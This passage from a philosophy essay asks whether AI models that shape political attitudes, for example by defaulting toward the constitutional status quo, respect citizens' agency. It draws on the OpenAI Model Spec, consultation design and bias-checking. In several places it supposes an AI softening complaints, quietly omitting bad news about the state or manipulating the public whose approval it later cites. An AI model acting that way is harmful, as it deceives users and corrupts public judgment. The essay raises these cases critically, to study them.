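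The duty might extend to AI if one system became so central to courts, hospitals and schools that people could not do without it. OpenAI already compares AI's likely role in society to that of basic internet infrastructure. But people who depend on a private electricity company mainly have a duty to the state to obey the laws that govern the grid. That duty gives the company no authority over what they think.

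Schouten's version of the reply applies better to an AI system. She argued that some laws so clearly serve interests everyone shares that they need no vote. By similar reasoning, a company need not ask the public before refusing to help anyone make a bomb, and it would be right to refuse even if most users disagreed. This reasoning covers some of the hard rules in the Model Spec, but not a default that favours the electoral college, because people can protect one another's basic interests with or without an electoral college.

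The reply works for a just state whose citizens happen to use AI. If justice alone gives the state its right to rule, an AI system that makes citizens fonder of the state does not weaken that right. But their approval becomes weaker evidence that the state is just, as it does with patriotic lessons.

Several writers on AI make this point about preferences in general. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) notes that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a record of people's preferences does not show where they came from. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Kanwal and Tran conclude that if we judge a system only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences, we can't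 tell whether it respects people's agency or has shaped them into compliance.

AI could also affect complaints, which are often the best evidence of injustice. With its help, a tenant who struggles to write a formal letter can send a clear one, which may alert the government to abuses it would have missed. But if the AI softens every letter a little, officials will underestimate how angry people are, and they will have no unsoftened letters for comparison.

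### Asking for a verdict

The reply about dispositions relies on the long gap between childhood lessons and adult judgment. But an adult can ask a chatbot whether the constitution deserves her support and get an answer within seconds. Whether the chatbot leaves her judgment free then depends on how it responds.

OpenAI's current rules are fairly close to the reply. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists human agency among the values in the October revision. This value means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Models should approach questions objectively by default. Users and the businesses that build applications on the models can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not adopt one merely because the user seems to want to hear it.

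Mowshowitz quotes a passage that goes further, warning that a model "that privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment. A model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email and help her reconsider, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Applied to politics, this resembles Brighouse's insistence on actual consent. Even if a model could predict that Dana would endorse the constitution after a year of study, she would not yet have endorsed it.

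OpenAI also commits to never using system messages, the background instructions that accompany a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. But suppose an education ministry built a civics tutor on one of OpenAI's models and instructed it to speak warmly of the constitution. The instruction would be explicit, as the rules on perspective require, but the pupils might never see it. Whether other parts of the Spec would forbid such a tutor is a separate question that matters a great deal for this reply.

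Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and says Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models instead emphasizes character and virtue. He thinks the October revision has, if anything, widened the difference.

Rules and good character each have an advantage as ways to protect users' independent judgment. If a company publishes a rule that its models should be objective, outsiders can send them thousands of political questions and look for a slant. A model with good character might do better where no rule applies, for example by noticing that someone has begun to ask for its opinion before forming their own. But this is harder for outsiders to test, and they may disagree with the company about what good character is. Teachers face a similar choice between giving children rules and shaping their dispositions.

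Published rules also do not guarantee how models behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own guidelines. It used each developer's own models to judge that developer's compliance and found gaps of up to 20 per cent. Models have changed since then, and OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, but it also says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

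Edelman and colleagues have a more basic worry about values written as ordinary text, and they give the developer-written Model Spec as an example. Such text has no structure that separates real values from slogans or shows how the values support one another. "Strengthen human agency" could mean giving Dana the arguments and leaving her to decide, or giving her a clear answer so that she has time for something else.

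A model that gives Dana a verdict isn't necessarily conditioning her. She may ask her uncle what he thinks, and a verdict with reasons gives her something to assess. Under P2, the test is whether the model would have given the same verdict on a bad constitution. So the dispositions reply fails when models give verdicts, but the objection succeeds only if those verdicts don't depend on what deserves support.

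AI may also give people a disposition that schools never could, the habit of asking the system first. We can describe this habit without naming a state, so it passes the naming test. But how well it does on the evidence test depends entirely on the system. People with the habit will hear bad news about the state as long as the system reports it accurately, but if the system starts to leave such news out, they may not notice, and millions of them could be misled at once.

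### Criticism from the same source

At thirty, Dana could examine her patriotic upbringing with the help of a biography that her school had not written. Later scrutiny depends on outside help of this kind. If a pervasive AI system had shaped her attitudes instead, the help might come from that same system. It might recommend the biography, summarise it, and answer her questions about whether the summary is fair.

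However, an AI system can also offer criticism that most schools cannot. Brighouse wanted believers in rival ideologies to visit the classroom, but few schools can find a communist, an anarchist and a defender of states' rights who are all available. A chatbot can argue for each of their positions at any hour, at any reading level, and for as long as the user likes. It does not fully replace the visitors, who would believe what they were saying, but most citizens would never have met such people anyway.

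This reply depends on distinguishing changes in values that a person would endorse after reflection and deliberation from those that come from pressure or manipulation. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to recognise this distinction. Kanwal and Tran turn endorsement into a test of how dissatisfied a person is with what has happened to her, judged by her final preferences.

Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed, would pass this test because she thoroughly approves of her new values. So would anyone whom an AI system had influenced completely. But Kanwal and Tran do not rely on the test alone. Beth's change would exceed their limit on the size and speed of changes. They also require that a system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences.

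The rule about factual beliefs would probably catch the story of the tired seamstress, which leaves children with a false belief about who Parks was. It would not clearly catch a system that told Dana every relevant fact but always began with the ones that favour the constitution. She needs some outside check for that kind of bias.

Dana could run a simple check by asking the system the teacher's question about an unequal foreign senate, then asking about Wyoming and California in a new conversation. If its answers condemn one arrangement and excuse the other without giving a relevant difference, she has found a bias. She could also ask for sources and read a few. Researchers can run thousands of such comparisons and publish the results, which would be much harder to do with teachers.

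People will do this only if they remain able and inclined to. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine a hospital where AI helps radiologists read scans. Young doctors learn to see patterns as the AI marks them, while older doctors lose skills they no longer practise and catch fewer of the errors the AI misses. If Dana relies on a chatbot for fifty years to find the flaws in every argument, she may likewise become worse at finding flaws in the chatbot's own arguments.

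AI can strengthen this reply more than any of the others. A citizen who uses the system to find critics, and checks some of its claims against other sources, can examine her country more thoroughly than almost anyone could before. But if she only asks the system whether it has been fair, its answer adds little to what it has already told her.

### Whether a state needs AI to make people loyal

The stability reply relies on the claim that a state cannot last unless it teaches loyalty. Schools have long taught loyalty, and Galston could point to democracies that had always used them. No state has comparable experience with AI. Democracies lasted for generations before chatbots existed, so they did not need chatbots to make their citizens loyal.

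A defender could answer that if foreign governments or extremist groups use AI to turn citizens against a democracy, the loyalty that was enough in 1990 may not be enough now. This answer has some support from the experiments in which a model made people less sure of their political views but could not make them surer. If attachment to a country is also easier to weaken than to strengthen, the attackers have an advantage over the state.

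But the same experiments suggest that an AI loyalty campaign would not work very well. A government has better options anyway. It can require companies to disclose who pays for political persuasion, teach people how AI persuasion works, and make sure models give accurate information about elections. None of these requires a model to praise the state, and a citizen who plans to vote against the government benefits from them as much as anyone.

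AI might also help a state earn loyalty in the way Rawls described, through fair cooperation that people can see. A tax office that used AI to answer questions correctly at any hour would give citizens a reason to think better of the state, though only a small one, since a government that jails its critics could also run an excellent tax office. But the citizens would be responding to something the state had done for them.

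The reply has almost no force in a settled democracy, but in a country just out of civil war it might justify a temporary instruction that models not repeat rumours about the other side. Engineers can give such an instruction an end date more easily than a ministry can withdraw a textbook. But the government that benefits could also extend it without much notice, so somebody outside the government would need the power to let it lapse.

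### Asking the public which values a model should have

Companies have begun to consult the public about how their models behave. OpenAI says it has often changed the Model Spec in response to public feedback, which it gathers through forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to get democratic input. This seems better than deciding everything in private. But if a company consults the public after its model has influenced them for ten years, their feedback may partly reflect that influence.

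Imagine an AI model that most adults use. When people ask it about changing the constitution, by default it begins with the case for keeping things as they are and gives that case more space. After ten years, the company surveys a large random sample of adults and asks whether the model should keep this default or begin with the case for change. Sixty per cent choose to keep it. The company announces that its model has the values the public chose.

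Whether that is true depends on how the public would have voted if the model had been different. Suppose, with invented figures, that the public would have split evenly without any influence, and that ten years with either default moves ten per cent of the public towards it. If the company had begun with the case for change, 60 per cent would now vote for change. Either way, the company could truthfully report a clear majority for its own default, so the vote is not evidence of which default is better.

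The consultation is more useful if people would otherwise have split 75 to 25 in favour of the existing default. Ten years with that default would raise its support to 85 per cent, and ten years with the opposite default would lower it to 65, so the public would choose it either way. A company can therefore learn something from a consultation if the majority is too large to be plausibly explained by its model's influence, but it needs a fair estimate of that influence before it sees the result.

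The hospital that Trivedi and colleagues imagine has the same problem. The doctors confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from their confirmations. If a company adjusts its model after every public consultation, the answers shape the model and the model shapes the next answers, so an early accident can come to look like a settled public value.

Some of the answers may not express real opinions. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of evidence that people answer questions about which they have no view, or form one on the spot. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that on several political issues people's answers at one time had little to do with their answers at another. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that ratings used to train AI have the same weakness. When they removed the least consistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority's judgment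 changed for 18.6 per cent of the prompts.

They recommend asking people the same question again later, rewording it and changing the order of the options. A company should do all this. But these tests show whether a preference is stable, and an opinion that a model has reinforced every week for ten years may be very stable. If heavy users are more consistent for this reason, removing inconsistent people from the survey would give heavy users more weight.

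The survey may also influence its own results. Kanwal and Tran note that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the facts are the same. A company that writes the questions, or lets its model explain them, could affect the results without intending to.

A better consultation would begin years earlier. The company could give a randomly chosen group of users the opposite default, with their permission, and see how their votes differed from other users' votes. An independent body could write the questions and invite critics of the model to speak to some of the participants before they voted. If those participants voted like the ones who had not heard the critics, the company would have some reason to think that the majority's view could withstand criticism. The company should also say in advance what it will do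 if the vote goes against it.

These steps cost money, and a company that likes its default has little reason to pay for them. But Trivedi and colleagues argue that arrangements last only while people accept them, and that acceptance erodes when people have no real say in decisions that affect them. A consultation that would have endorsed anything gives people only the appearance of a say, and some will eventually notice.

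The company might have avoided part of the problem by asking people what they wanted before the model became popular enough to influence them. But many would have been guessing, because they had never lived with such a system. People who have used it for ten years know much more, and some of what they know should change their minds. The company would do best to survey people at both times and, where the answers differ, find out whether people can say what they have learned since the first survey.
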